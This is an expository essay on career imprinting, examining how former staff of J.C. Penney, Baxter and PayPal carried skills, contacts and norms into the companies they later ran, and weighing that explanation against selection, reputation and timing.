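# Career imprinting: how former staff carry an employer's norms into new organizations

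## What a career imprint is and how it could pass between organizations

A career imprint is the set of skills, contacts, confidence and assumptions that people take from a formative employer and keep after leaving it. Management scholars use the idea to explain why former colleagues who go on to run companies often run them in similar ways. They have applied it to managers who left Baxter, a hospital supply company, for the young biotechnology industry, and to lawyers who left one firm to found another. The idea is also relevant to AI companies, because former OpenAI staff founded its rival Anthropic. It is usually fairly easy to show that people brought skills and contacts with them, but harder to show that they brought norms, which are shared expectations about how work ought to be done.

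Sam Walton, who founded Walmart, repeated a practice of his first employer. In June 1940, three days after graduating, he became a management trainee at a J.C. Penney store in Des Moines, Iowa, where he stayed about eighteen months. James Cash Penney, the chain's founder, called his hourly workers "associates". Around 1971, Walton began calling his own store workers associates and extended profit sharing to them. In his autobiography, *Sam Walton Made in America* (Walton and Huey, 1992), he says he supposes he always had Penney's usage "in the back of my head".

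However, the same passage gives a second origin. On a tennis holiday in England, Walton saw a London shop sign that presented the firm's workers as partners, and he says the sign prompted him to try the idea. He had not treated his clerks as partners in the decades between leaving Penney's and that holiday, and by his own account he paid them as little as he could. One of his early managers recalls raising the Fayetteville clerks from 50 to 75 cents an hour in 1955. Walton then called to tell him that the company gave five-cent raises.

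### Sensitive periods and socialization

Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik, in their review *Imprinting* (2013), define imprinting in three parts. First, there is a sensitive period, a short transition when a person or organization is unusually open to influence. Second, during that period the person or organization takes on characteristics that reflect the surroundings. Third, those characteristics persist after the surroundings change. The third part matters most for former staff, because a habit that ends with the job may have been only compliance.

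The term "imprinting" comes from the study of animals. In the 1930s the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz described how newly hatched goslings attach themselves to the first moving thing they see, including Lorenz himself, and keep following it. In a 1965 essay, "Social Structure and Organizations", the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe similarly argued that founders can only use the methods of organizing that exist in their day, and that organizations of a given type tend to keep the structure of the period when that type arose.

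Applied to careers, the idea concerns a single person changing jobs. Tilcsik, in *How does your early career imprint shape your future success?*, describes how people's routines temporarily unfreeze when they leave education for work or move into a very different kind of job. After the routines settle again, people still learn, but more slowly.

It is less clear how long people remain impressionable. Monica Higgins, the Harvard Business School professor who wrote *Career Imprints* (2005), compares new graduates to a blank slate. *Can’t Shake It*, a Black Enterprise magazine article that quotes her, puts the impressionable years between graduation and the end of one's thirties. A recruiter in the same article estimates that it takes about five years to become a typical Procter & Gamble employee. Fifteen years is too long to be a short period of transition, and the theory rules out less as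 the period gets longer. Tilcsik's version seems easier to test because it predicts strong influence just after a change of role, at any age.

Newcomers are so open to influence partly because of socialization, the process by which they learn an organization's norms and come to treat them as normal. *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues, 2024) describes uncertainty reduction theory, which long dominated this research. According to the theory, newcomers are anxious because they do not yet know the tasks, the colleagues or what others expect, so they have a strong motive to find out how things are done and to do them that way.

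Newcomers learn much of this by copying. Dwayne Crawford, a nonprofit executive whose first job was at IBM, told Black Enterprise that he watched how the senior sales representatives dressed, behaved and handled deals. At Penney's, Walton worked under Duncan Majors, a store manager who kept his trainees working from 6:30 a.m. until 7 or 8 p.m. and had them over on Sundays to play cards and ping-pong and talk about retailing. Majors once waved his $65,000 bonus check in front of them. Walton writes that they all wanted to become managers like him.

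Employers can strengthen this influence by how they bring people in. Ashforth and Saks, in *Socialization tactics*, surveyed business school graduates four and ten months into new jobs. Some employers used a structured approach, typically training newcomers as a group in a set sequence, while others left newcomers to work out the job individually. Graduates under the structured approach reported less stress, less confusion about their role, more commitment to the organization and fewer attempts to change how their job was done, but graduates rated their own performance higher where the approach was more individual. The results fit the idea that a structured start makes people accept the job as it is, though they are self-reported, and ten months is too soon to show what anyone kept after leaving.

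### What an imprint contains

In Bridgespan's *Career Imprinting* (2016), an interview by a consultancy for nonprofits, Higgins divides an imprint into four components:

- **Capabilities** are the skills that people acquire at the employer.
- **Connections** are the relationships and alliances they form there.
- **Confidence** is their belief that they can learn and get work done in particular ways.
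- **Cognition** is what they come to assume about the best way to work, along with wider beliefs about the world.

Norms belong under cognition, the hardest of the four to observe. Researchers can find capabilities in training records and connections in lists of co-founders and investors. They mostly have to infer assumptions from behavior, and people may behave the same way without sharing those assumptions. Before he opened Walmart, Walton ran variety stores as a franchisee of Ben Franklin, a chain that supplied an accounting system and many rules. He broke most of the rules but kept the accounting system, which he was still using in his first five or six Walmart stores. Someone who looked only at his ledgers would correctly see that he had kept a capability from Ben Franklin, but would be wrong to infer that he had kept its norms too.

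Higgins also distinguishes an imprint from a culture. A culture consists of norms and values that employees share, and in a healthy organization it often stays much the same for a long time. An imprint grows out of the jobs and experiences that a group of people had at a particular time and place. A strong culture strengthens imprinting, as does hiring many people at once and giving them similar work. But two generations of staff could leave the same company with different imprints. According to Tilcsik, one reason is that the company's fortunes shape newcomers, as do its managers and mentors. Someone who joins in a bad year may learn to avoid risk, whatever the induction program teaches. When someone worked at a firm, and in what job, may therefore matter as much as which firm it was.

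### The four links

To say that a norm passed from one organization to another through a former employee is to make four claims at once:

1. The employer changed the person, who did not already hold the norm on arrival.
2. The change lasted after the person left.
3. The person gained authority in another organization, as a founder or a senior manager.
4. The new organization adopted the norm, and did so because of that person.

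All four links have to hold. As an invented example, if each held in seven cases out of ten, independently of the others, all four would hold in about one case out of four. The links are probably not independent, since someone whom an employer changed deeply is more likely to stay changed, but good evidence for one link still does not establish the others. Tilcsik found lasting effects of early conditions among people in professional services, and named as his next question whether people carry such imprints to other organizations.

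The main alternative explanation for the first link is selection, meaning that the organization hired people who already had the trait, or such people chose to apply. Walton, for example, traces Walmart's famous frugality to his childhood in the Depression, and says that respect for a dollar was strongly ingrained in him before he took any full-time job. Without his account, it would be easy to credit a lesson from James Cash Penney, who once visited the Des Moines store and showed him how to wrap a parcel neatly with very little paper and twine.

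If recruits already differed from other people on their first day and the gap did not grow afterwards, that would support selection. Evidence that they started out much like everyone else and gradually adopted the employer's norms would support socialization. Researchers can also compare recruits with applicants who narrowly missed the job, or study settings where someone else decided where people worked first.

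One rival to the second link is adaptation, in which the new workplace socializes people in turn and their old expectations fade. In *Unpacking Prior Experience*, Dokko, Wilk and Rothbard (2008) tested what experienced workers bring with them, using the career histories of everyone who applied to the call centers of a large American insurer. They separated experience in related jobs from the knowledge and skill that the insurer's work required. Related experience raised skill, and skill raised performance. But among workers of equal skill, those with more related experience performed worse.

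Dokko and colleagues attribute this to norms and mental habits from earlier employers. Many large insurers expect claims adjusters to haggle with customers over the settlement. The insurer they studied charged premium prices and competed on service, so an adjuster who kept haggling there was doing the job badly, even if he haggled well. A manager there described an adjuster, hired from a competitor, who answered a complaint about a late appraiser by giving the customer the appraiser's phone number. The manager thought the adjuster should have called the appraiser himself.

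This is fairly good evidence that people bring more than skill from one firm to another, but weaker evidence that they bring norms in particular. The study infers the old habits from the shortfall in performance that skill does not explain. The shortfall did vary with workers' adaptability and their fit with the insurer's culture, as one would expect if habits caused it. The study also distinguishes norms, which come from a culture, from scripts, which are routines that a person builds up by repetition and then follows without thinking, but the two cannot be separated using performance ratings. By including the unsuccessful applicants, the researchers corrected for the insurer's choice of whom to hire, but not for how earlier employers had chosen the same people.

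People also adapted somewhat, as their earlier experience mattered less for their skill the longer they stayed at the insurer. People from different former employers should still differ after years in the same new workplace if they carry an imprint, but converge if they adapt.

Alumni ties are another possible alternative to the second link. Former staff often keep hiring, funding and advising one another, and they could keep following a norm because their friends do, without any lasting change in themselves. If people who have lost touch with old colleagues still follow the norm, that favors an imprint. If following it depends on current contact with old colleagues, and hardly at all on how long someone worked at the firm, the network is the better explanation.

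Reputation is the rival explanation at the third link. Other firms seek out Procter & Gamble's product managers because they regard them as some of the best trained in their field, and in Bridgespan's interview Higgins advises organizations in flux to look for candidates with a particular imprint. A board that follows this advice may have settled on the change before it hires anyone. Reputation would also explain why former staff of a famous company fill so many senior posts even if the company did little to change them. In that case, a short stay should help someone get those posts nearly as much as a long one. If former staff do carry an imprint, those who stayed longer or worked closer to the center of the firm should behave more like it once they are in charge.

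Former staff who reach positions of authority are not a random sample of all former staff, and better data may not fix this. In *Experience and Entrepreneurship*, Rider, Thompson and colleagues had detailed career histories, including cases in which workers lost their jobs and so could not choose to stay. They found that the likelihood of starting a business first rises and then falls as people gain experience, across various industries and jobs, but they stress that it was still hard to infer why.

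Founders are the easiest case for the fourth link, because their early decisions tend to set a lasting pattern for the organization. The insurer's adjusters had no such power, and their managers judged them by the insurer's standards. Higgins observes that an executive who brings in a group of old colleagues gets people who understand one another immediately, at some risk of groupthink. Such a group could plausibly establish its norms where a lone recruit would fail.

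But organizations also adopt practices that none of their leaders learned on the job. Walton spent his lunch hours in Des Moines looking around competing stores, and before opening Walmart he visited the headquarters of the important discount chains and questioned their presidents. According to the Archbridge Institute, even Walmart's name was partly inspired by Fed-Mart, a San Diego chain where he had never worked. If a practice spreads through copying by outsiders, firms without any former staff of the original company should adopt it at about the same time and rate as firms that have them. EBSCO's biography of Walton says that the "Penney idea", a seven-point business philosophy, influenced the ten rules he later wrote for Walmart. This does not necessarily show a career imprint, because Penney's philosophy was no secret and a retailer who had never worked there could have borrowed from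 it.

Two firms may also resemble each other because they developed in the same period. *Imprinting through inheritance*, a study of family trees of firms, tried to separate this influence from inheritance from parent firms by comparing generations. Conditions in the founding era strongly affected how entrepreneurial the first generation was but had no effect on later generations, each of which resembled the one before it. This is evidence that a shared period is not the whole explanation. However, being entrepreneurial is a broad trait, and firms could inherit it through skills and contacts as easily as through norms.

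Practices that harm the new organization may be the best evidence that a career imprint has passed to it, because outsiders have good reason to copy a method that works and little reason to copy one that doesn't. Suppose a founder learned to haggle over claims at one insurer, then started another that promised generous service. If the new insurer's adjusters haggled too, copying would be a poor explanation.

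## Baxter's managers and the biotechnology industry

Higgins developed the idea of a career imprint to explain why a surprising number of the people running young American biotechnology companies in the 1980s and 1990s had worked for Baxter (*Career Imprints*). Baxter, a company near Chicago, sold blood bags, artificial kidneys and intravenous solutions to hospitals. It was smaller than the big drug companies and did no genetic engineering of its own.

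Higgins assembled the career histories of about 3,200 biotechnology executives. *Where Do Alliances Come From?*, by Kim and Higgins, describes the same number of career histories, all of managers who took biotechnology firms public between 1979 and 1996. The publisher puts the number of companies at 800, though one bookseller's description of the book mistakenly gives it as 3,200. She also interviewed former Baxter managers and compared Baxter's imprint with those of Merck, Johnson & Johnson and Abbott. In an appendix, she analyzed Baxter's effect on the success of stock market listings.

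According to getAbstract's summary of the book *Career Imprints*, former Baxter managers helped launch roughly a quarter of all new biotechnology start-ups between 1979 and 1996. "All" is probably too broad, because the career histories come from firms that reached the stock market and so would leave out start-ups that folded earlier. A quarter is still a lot for one employer, but it would overstate former Baxter managers' share of all start-ups if they were unusually good at getting firms listed or if investors were unusually keen to back them.

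### Running a subsidiary at twenty-nine

In the 1960s Baxter's chief executive, William Graham, decided to recruit top graduates from the leading business schools. One of them was Gabriel Schmergel, a Hungarian refugee who joined from Harvard in 1967 and later ran Genetics Institute, a biotechnology company in Massachusetts. In *Gabriel Schmergel*, an oral history recorded in 2011 and 2012, he recalls that Graham came to Harvard to interview candidates himself. Recruits started as assistants to senior executives and spent a year or two on projects. Those who did well got a large operation to run, and Baxter encouraged the others to look for work elsewhere.

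One of Schmergel's first projects was a negotiation in the Middle East. He packed for a week, realized the work would take much longer and phoned his boss, Charlie Schwartz, who told him to come back when he was done. The negotiation took six weeks. In 1969, when Schmergel was 29, Schwartz asked him to take over the German subsidiary, which was missing its budgets, and to fly out the next day. Schmergel arrived in Munich with a letter authorizing him to dismiss the general manager, a war veteran about twice his age, and to negotiate the settlement. Schwartz was in Japan. When the sales manager missed Schmergel's first meeting with the sales force, Schmergel also fired him and promoted a district manager he had just met.

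About two years later Baxter put him in charge of a Belgian factory with 500 workers, although he had never run a factory and spoke no French. He asked to keep responsibility for Germany too, and his boss agreed.

Henri Termeer, who later led the biotechnology company Genzyme, got the German job in 1976 in much the same way. In *Henri Termeer*, an oral history recorded between 2006 and 2011, he says that the president of his division phoned on a Monday to offer him the post, and that he flew to Europe that night. His new boss was Schmergel, by then Baxter's vice president for Europe. Schmergel met the incumbent for dinner at Munich airport and got his resignation, while Termeer hid behind a pillar. Termeer took over at seven the next morning, and by ten everyone below management was on strike. Schmergel stayed for a few hours and then left without telling Termeer, because he wanted him to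 be independent.

Schmergel managed Termeer the way Schwartz had managed him. He also copied Graham's recruiting by going to INSEAD, a French business school, in 1975 and hiring a graduate, Tuan Ha-Ngoc, as his assistant. This is good evidence that managers at Baxter passed this way of managing on to one another. However, Schmergel was still at Baxter, where his superiors expected him to manage like this, so it does not show whether he would have done the same elsewhere.

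Rapid growth may partly explain these early promotions. By the two men's recollections, Baxter's annual sales rose from about $70 million in 1967 to about $270 million in 1973. A company growing that fast soon has more senior posts than experienced managers, so Baxter probably had few alternatives to promoting young people, though it may also have believed in testing them.

### Why biotechnology firms wanted these managers

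In late 1980, Genetics Institute had two Harvard molecular biologists, Mark Ptashne and Tom Maniatis, and a five-page list of about fifty possible projects. Investors had committed $6 million but would not release it until a business person joined. Schmergel recalls that no products of genetic engineering were on the market yet and that nobody knew how regulators would react to them.

He joined in April 1981. By June the company had five staff, including him, in an abandoned hospital building in Boston. He looked for laboratory space and ordered equipment himself. Later he negotiated with the mayor of Cambridge over a permanent site and persuaded a bank to finance the building, although banks generally refused to lend to biotechnology companies at the time.

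Running a Baxter subsidiary was reasonably good preparation for running a biotechnology company. The German subsidiary that Termeer ran had its own sales, distribution, regulatory and clinical staff, and it grew from about 100 people to about 300 while he was there. As general manager, he had to manage every side of the business, far from headquarters. Someone who had risen through a single department of a large drug company would have had less practice at that.

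Baxter's products also helped prepare its managers for biotechnology. The company extracted Factor VIII, the clotting protein that most people with hemophilia lack, from blood plasma. The plasma could carry hepatitis and the supply was uncertain, so several biotechnology firms hoped to produce the protein by genetic engineering instead. Termeer ran Baxter's German subsidiary, which sold Factor VIII to specialist clinics, and he says he learned there how societies treat people with rare genetic diseases. Genzyme's first major drug treated another such disease, Gaucher disease.

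Former Baxter managers also knew whom to ask for money. When Schmergel resigned, he told Baxter that his new company would want corporate partners. Six months later he returned to ask for an investment, and Baxter initially put in $10 million. Another early investor was Sandoz, a drug company whose executives Schmergel had met while working in Europe.

The evidence above concerns capabilities and connections. The comparison with Abbott is more useful for understanding assumptions about how to work. Abbott was also a health-care company near Chicago and competed with Baxter in hospital products, but Higgins describes its imprint as centered on sales. That imprint would have been less useful in a firm that had nothing to sell for years. If she is right about Abbott, neither the region nor the industry is enough to explain Baxter's record. The comparison cannot show whether the two companies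 shaped people differently or hired different people.

Baxter prepared Schmergel poorly in some respects. It kept research and development in the United States, so he had run almost everything in Europe except research. At Genetics Institute the senior scientists reported to him for about a year, though he says he could not possibly understand and supervise their work. He also could not leave them to succeed or fail on their own, as Baxter had left him. He says such people "cannot be pushed too hard" and have to be nudged and convinced, and that years of doing this burned him out.

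### Selection, reputation and timing

Both men had led people before Baxter hired them. Schmergel led an army platoon at 23, and some of his sergeants were Korean War veterans. Termeer managed warehouses for the Dutch air force at 19 or 20, supervising fifty-year-old sergeants. He says those two years were formative for his self-confidence and taught him that he wanted to run something. Schmergel describes Baxter's treatment of recruits as "sink or swim", but he traces his own sink-or-swim management style to arriving in America as a teenager who spoke no English.

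When Baxter recruited Termeer, it wanted people who knew European languages and cultures and could become general managers in Europe. Schmergel, who also had an offer from Dow Chemical, chose Baxter partly because he thought his foreign background would help him there and might hurt him at a standard Midwestern firm. The trial period then narrowed the group further, since those who did badly had to leave.

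These two cases offer fairly strong evidence of selection, but Baxter may still have added something. Termeer says he also gained a lot of confidence in Munich, and he probably would not have learned to sell Factor VIII in the army. Comparing Baxter's recruits with similar people who went elsewhere, such as Harvard graduates who turned down Baxter for Dow, would help measure the company's contribution.

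Baxter's name probably also helped its former managers. Termeer recalls that venture capitalists wanted managers from more mature companies, "particularly Baxter", and that he and other Baxter executives got many calls. Some of the best evidence for this explanation comes from Higgins's own research on biotechnology firms. In *Getting Off to a Good Start* (2003), she and Ranjay Gulati argue that a young firm has little record of its own, so the banks that handle stock market listings treat the past employers of its managers and directors as a sign of legitimacy. Their *Stacking the deck* (2006) found that investors' decisions also depended on whether managers had worked for prominent organizations such as drug companies, and that the bank's prestige did not account for this. Kim and Higgins found that the status of managers' former employers was also related to the status of the alliance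 partners their firm attracted.

A successful listing is weak evidence that Baxter made people better managers, because investors largely decide whether a listing succeeds, and they may favor a chief executive whoworked at Baxter. Drug approvals would be a better test, because regulators have no reason to care where a chief executive trained.

Reputation does not explain everything, however. Merck and Johnson & Johnson were much bigger and better known than Baxter, so investors choosing on reputation alone should have preferred their managers. Perhaps they did, and those managers were less willing to leave. Before they met Schmergel, the investors in Genetics Institute had interviewed a senior manager from ITT, a conglomerate, and Jan Leschly, who later became head of the drug company Squibb. They evidently wanted someone with experience at a large company and would have accepted a manager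 from any of several.

Baxter's managers also had reasons to leave at the right time. By 1980 Schmergel was 40 and president of an international division with 12,000 employees, but his boss was only two years older, and the chief executive was two years older than that. Schmergel was tired of traveling, and some of his business school classmates had sold companies and were worth about twenty times as much as he was. A company that promotes people very young will, some years later, have many ambitious executives of about the same age and few posts left to give them. This could explain much of the exodus even if the managers shared no beliefs about how to run a company.

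Termeer left because Baxter moved toward medical devices and away from science after Vernon Loucks succeeded Graham as chief executive. A consulting firm had told the company it was too late to enter biotechnology. Baxter would not let Termeer build up genetic engineering in his division, so he worked with outside firms, including Schmergel's Genetics Institute, and came to know the industry that way. He moved to Genzyme in 1983.

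The same imprint would probably have been less useful in another decade. In 1981 hardly anyone had managed a biotechnology company, so investors had to choose among people from other industries. By the 1990s they could hire someone who had already worked at a successful one, which Kim and Higgins treat as a separate kind of background that could attract partners. Baxter was changing too. Schmergel notes that American companies later organized themselves by worldwide product line instead of by country, which would have left fewer posts like the one in Munich. Recruits who joined under Loucks also entered a company that Termeer thought was losing its courage to do new things, so by Higgins's theory they should have left with a different imprint.

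### What the former managers brought to their new firms

Schmergel and Termeer were not strictly founders. The investors had already incorporated Genetics Institute when Schmergel arrived, and Genzyme was about a year and a half old, with 17 employees in Massachusetts, when Termeer joined. Both men had to work with scientists who had their own ideas about how to run a laboratory. Ptashne and Maniatis spent most weekends with Schmergel around Ptashne's kitchen table, deciding which scientists to hire and what research to do. The two scientists also wanted the permanent laboratory within fifteen minutes of Harvard Square.

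The men who ran Genetics Institute and Genzyme had the same training at Baxter, and one had been the other's boss, but they disagreed about something as basic as how to pay for research. Genetics Institute relied on large corporate partners from the start, and often gave up the rights to a product in Europe or Japan while keeping the American market. Termeer wanted Genzyme to own its technology, so he did not want research contracts with major corporations to support it. Genzyme grew in small steps and sold diagnostic enzymes and laboratory chemicals to bring in money. If Baxter had given its managers a common set of beliefs about how to build a company, one would expect the two companies to be more alike in this respect.

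The managers did share a willingness to act on their own judgment. In 1985 Termeer asked eight scientists whether Genzyme should continue with its treatment for Gaucher disease. An early trial had failed, and the enzyme had to come from enormous numbers of human placentas. The scientists advised him to stop, partly because they expected gene therapy to arrive soon. He carried on, and regulators approved the drug in 1991. Termeer's own explanation was that he had watched one small boy recover on the treatment and get worse again whenever the enzyme ran out, so his persistence may not have come from confidence he acquired at Baxter.

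Schmergel's way of delegating is a better candidate for a norm he kept. Ha-Ngoc recalled at a reunion that Schmergel had given him impossible jobs, and Schmergel says he told Ha-Ngoc not to come back until he had finished, much like what Schwartz had said about the Middle East. But demanding bosses with no connection to Baxter evidently managed the same way. When Schmergel proposed a site for the new laboratory, Bill Paley, who had built CBS and was one of the company's investors, told him not to come back until he had looked at every available property in the area.

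Baxter also seems less central when the industry is considered as a whole. Walter Powell and Kurt Sandholtz studied the first 26 biotechnology firms and traced some of their founding models to drug companies and one to university science. The academic model matters here because it did not come from a business executive. Even at a company run by a former Baxter manager, the laboratories may have followed norms that scientists brought from their universities, and the chief executive's career history would not show this.

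### Memories of a former employer

Most of what we know about life inside Baxter comes from people describing it decades later. By then they knew how their careers had turned out, which can change what they remember as important. Fetzer's study of former staff of the Eames Office, the California design studio of Charles and Ray Eames, shows how people reconstruct an employer's influence in hindsight. They can do this without lying or exaggerating. Someone who becomes a chief executive has good reason to look back for early signs of it, and a week in Munich at 29 is more interesting to recount than several years of budget meetings.

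The theory may also have affected the managers' memories. Termeer gave his first oral history interview in May 2006, a year after Higgins's book came out. He brought the book up while describing how Baxter had recruited him, explained the idea of a career imprint to the interviewer and mentioned that the book had "a big piece" on him. His account therefore cannot count as independent support for hers. Schmergel's account, given five years after Termeer's, may have the same problem. Robert Carpenter, who also worked at Baxter and founded several biotechnology companies, wrote in an endorsement of the book that Baxter had the most profound influence on his life and career and on those of his colleagues. He may well be right about himself, but his colleagues' accounts were more mixed.

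*Baxter's busy alumni network* (BioCentury, January 1996) reported on Boston Medical Investors, a group of biotechnology executives who had started their careers at Baxter. Carpenter led it, and Termeer and Schmergel were members. The group had backed VacTex, a vaccine company formed by another biotechnology firm, Procept. Procept's chief executive, Stanley Erck, also belonged to the group. So former Baxter managers were investing together, and in one another's projects, nine years before Higgins's book gave their shared background a name. The article is good evidence of an alumni network, but it does not show whether its members ran their companies alike.

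Interviews are more reliable about the facts of a career than about what shaped it. People are likely to remember which job they got, how old they were and how much notice they had, and other people or company records can often confirm it. Schmergel's and Termeer's descriptions of the same subsidiary, seven years apart, fit together well. Nothing similar can confirm their explanations of why they became the managers they did, since neither knows how he would have turned out at Dow. Their remarks about the army, the air force and emigration therefore deserve some extra weight. Termeer, at least, knew that a book credited Baxter, and he still traced his self-confidence to the air force.

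## PayPal's early staff and the companies they built

PayPal, an online payments company, became known for its former staff much sooner after they left than Baxter did. The auction site eBay bought PayPal for $1.5 billion in 2002. Five years later, *The PayPal Mafia* (O'Brien, 2007), a Fortune cover story, popularized the nickname for former staff who were running or funding a surprising number of internet companies. O'Brien and other reporters also asked how the founders had chosen their staff, which helps in judging what working at PayPal added.

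### Hiring friends

The company began in late 1998 as Confinity. Its founders included Max Levchin, a programmer from the University of Illinois, and Peter Thiel, who had studied philosophy and law at Stanford. In Stanford eCorner's *How We Attracted Our First People* (2004), Levchin recalls that the first six people all came through friends. He brought in Luke Nosek from Illinois, and Thiel brought in Ken Howery from Stanford. Levchin then had to persuade two engineers to move to California: Russel Simmons, a master's student, and Yu Pan, who worked for IBM in Minnesota. Simmons worried about upsetting his academic adviser and Pan didn't want to leave his ultimate frisbee team, but neither objected to the company's lack of funding.

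Jimmy Soni's history of PayPal, *The Founders* (2022), gives two reasons why the company hired friends, and Klingler-Vidra quotes both in a review of the book. Thiel thought that trust within a team was hard to build and that friends already had it. David Sacks, later the chief operating officer, said the company had to recruit friends because nobody else would work for it.

But the founders also looked for people like themselves. O'Brien reports that they wanted competitive, well-read people who were good at math, and that they avoided athletes and people with business degrees. Levchin turned down one candidate for saying he enjoyed basketball. He told O'Brien that it was all about "self-selecting for people just like you". He also liked recruiting students from the Midwest because they had few preconceptions about work, so he may have been selecting people who would readily adopt the company's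 norms as well as people who already agreed with him.

Some of the similarity among the early staff was political. Helft (2006) reports in *It Pays to Have Pals in Silicon Valley* that many of Thiel's recruits had worked on the Stanford Review, a libertarian publication he co-founded in 1987. Sacks was one of its editors, and in 1995, years before he joined the company, he and Thiel published a book attacking multiculturalism at Stanford.

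### From the merger to the sale

In early 2000 Confinity merged with X.com, an online bank that Elon Musk had founded on the same street in Palo Alto. The two companies had been fierce rivals. In Sequoia Capital's *PayPal*, a podcast episode from one of the company's investors, Soni describes a birthday cake at Confinity with "Die X.com, die" written on it. Within six months of the merger, the combined company had removed two chief executives, the second of them Musk. He wanted to replace its Unix systems with Microsoft's, which Levchin's engineers hated. Senior managers took signed resignation letters to the board, which put Thiel in charge.

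Most of X.com's staff then left or lost their jobs, according to Jeremy Stoppelman, an X.com engineer who stayed. He told O'Brien that some of them disliked the culture of constant intellectual combat. PayPal had therefore filtered its staff twice by 2002, at hiring and again after the merger.

PayPal was losing more than $10 million a month to thieves with stolen credit card numbers, and investors had almost stopped funding internet companies. The engineers dropped other work to deal with the fraud. One of them, David Gausebeck, suggested making new users retype distorted text that people could read but computers of the time mostly could not. He and Levchin built the test over a weekend, and the number of new accounts fell by half. Two colleagues from X.com thought of checking that a customer owned a bank account by sending it two tiny deposits and asking for the amounts. Levchin says that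 hundreds of other ideas failed.

Both methods later spread across the internet, mostly to companies that no former PayPal employee ran. Staff could take these skills with them, but outsiders could also copy them.

PayPal had distinctive working practices too. Thiel showed the whole staff the company's revenue, fraud losses and spending. Sacks walked into closed meetings, listened for three minutes and ended any he thought were pointless. Forrest (2014), in *How the ‘PayPal Mafia’ redefined success in Silicon Valley*, adds that the company usually promoted its best designer or engineer to lead the others instead of hiring an outside manager.

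These habits did not suit eBay. Keith Rabois, a PayPal executive, told Forrest that eBay's team came to the first integration meeting with a 137-page slide presentation and a three-hour slot to go through it. Sacks began flipping ahead twenty or thirty pages at a time. Premal Shah, a product manager, stayed for a year and quit over the constant presentations to layers of management. Thiel left on the day the sale closed. Within four years, all but 12 of the first 50 employees had left.

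The departures suggest that PayPal's staff did not simply adapt to eBay's norms. However, the founders had deliberately hired people who would dislike eBay's way of working, and the sale gave many of them enough money to leave.

### Yelp, YouTube and Slide

Reid Hoffman, a PayPal executive vice president, started LinkedIn, a networking site for professionals. Thiel co-founded Palantir, a data analysis company, and Sacks co-founded Yammer, a social network for workplaces. Musk founded the rocket company SpaceX and came to lead the carmaker Tesla. Unlike the OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic, they mostly started companies that did not compete with their old employer.

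Former PayPal colleagues worked closely together on Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses. In the summer of 2004 about sixteen people, most of them from PayPal, had lunch in San Francisco for Levchin's 29th birthday. Helft reports that the guests discussed how hard it was to find a good dentist. Stoppelman and Simmons developed the idea for Yelp on the walk back to Levchin's start-up incubator, where they both worked, and the next day Levchin agreed to invest $1 million. In Fortune's *Why Yelp's CEO turned down Google* (2014), Stoppelman says people at the incubator had already been looking for old media businesses to replace and had noticed the Yellow Pages. Rabois helped the founders prepare their investor presentation, and Thiel gave Stoppelman advice while they jogged. Levchin chaired the board until 2015, when he left to concentrate on Affirm, his lending company, according to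 Fortune's *PayPal co-founder Max Levchin resigns from Yelp's board* (2015).

YouTube's three founders, Chad Hurley, Steve Chen and Jawed Karim, had all worked at PayPal, and Pan was one of their first hires. Karim showed the site to Rabois at a barbecue in 2005. Rabois told Roelof Botha about it, a Sequoia partner who had been PayPal's chief financial officer, and Sequoia invested. Hoffman and Rabois also gave YouTube space in LinkedIn's offices, which had once been PayPal's.

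Former PayPal colleagues demonstrably supplied one another with money, co-founders, employees and even office space. The evidence that they also carried over working methods is weaker, but still fairly good. Sacks told Forrest that the later companies had very different products but that their founders had learned at PayPal how to make a start-up grow. For example, PayPal let sellers put its logo in their eBay listings, and YouTube later grew partly by letting people put its videos on other websites. O'Brien thinks the founders of Yelp and YouTube also learned at PayPal that a first idea is often wrong. PayPal began with payments between handheld devices, Yelp with a complicated email referral service and YouTube with video dating. But many successful start-ups change their product, including ones whose founders never worked at PayPal.

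Hurley, for example, gained confidence at PayPal. He arrived in California with an art degree and thought of building a successful company as something other people did. Watching Thiel and Levchin made it seem possible to him. PayPal is more likely to have given this confidence to a newcomer like Hurley than to Levchin, who had already worked on four start-ups, or Musk, who had already sold one.

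In 2007, O'Brien saw much less sign of PayPal's norms at the later companies. YouTube's office was quiet, but this may have reflected Google, which had bought the company by then. Slide, Levchin's photo-sharing company, had kept his extreme work ethic, but he had set the pace at PayPal too, so this may only show that he managed both companies the same way. Even Levchin had relaxed his hiring rules enough that his head of engineering was a former Stanford water polo player.

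Yelp is a more useful test. It was still independent, both founders came from PayPal and Levchin chaired the board, yet O'Brien found no sign there of PayPal's combative arguments. Stoppelman was going to parties and rarely slept under his desk. X.com had hired him, so Thiel and Levchin had not chosen him for being like them. Any PayPal norms he kept would therefore have been better evidence of socialization than the norms they kept. This is one reporter's impression of one company, but it suggests that people can keep an employer's contacts and methods without recreating its culture.

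### Investments and politics

The financial ties survived serious personal conflict. By 2007 Musk had invested in Thiel's hedge fund and in two of Sacks's companies, although both men had helped remove him as chief executive. Musk would not let Thiel invest in his companies at the time, but he later changed his mind. *'PayPal Mafia'*, a June 2025 newspaper article by Baron, lists investments by Thiel's Founders Fund in SpaceX and two other Musk companies. Sacks's investment firm had also backed Palantir and several of Musk's companies.

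The former staff's political beliefs are harder to trace to PayPal. Thiel had hoped that an online currency would weaken governments' power to tax. O'Brien writes that recruits who didn't share Thiel's anti-establishment streak when they arrived had acquired it by the time they left. That would be a clear case of socialization, but O'Brien gives no evidence of what anyone believed before joining.

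Any common outlook PayPal gave its staff did not extend to party politics. Hoffman supports Democrats, and Oreskovic (2024), in *The PayPal Mafia still rules Silicon Valley*, reports that he had clashed with Thiel and Sacks over their support for Donald Trump. It isn't clear that financial ties survived this split. Thiel invested in LinkedIn in the 2000s, long before the clash, and the more recent investments Baron lists are among Thiel, Musk and Sacks, who were by then on the same side.

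Musk, Thiel and Sacks gained considerable influence over the US government. Musk led the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency, until about the end of May 2025. Thiel helped his protégé JD Vance into the Senate and then the vice presidency. Sacks became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Mitchell (2026) reports in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that Sacks left that job in March 2026, having reached the 130-day limit for special government employees, and became co-chair of the president's science and technology council.

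Working at PayPal is a poor explanation for this alliance. Thiel and Sacks were already political allies at Stanford. In 2007 Musk told O'Brien that he, Thiel and Levchin were "not directly aligned philosophically", so if he and Thiel have since grown closer, they did so long after they stopped working together.

### Why similar companies produced no comparable network

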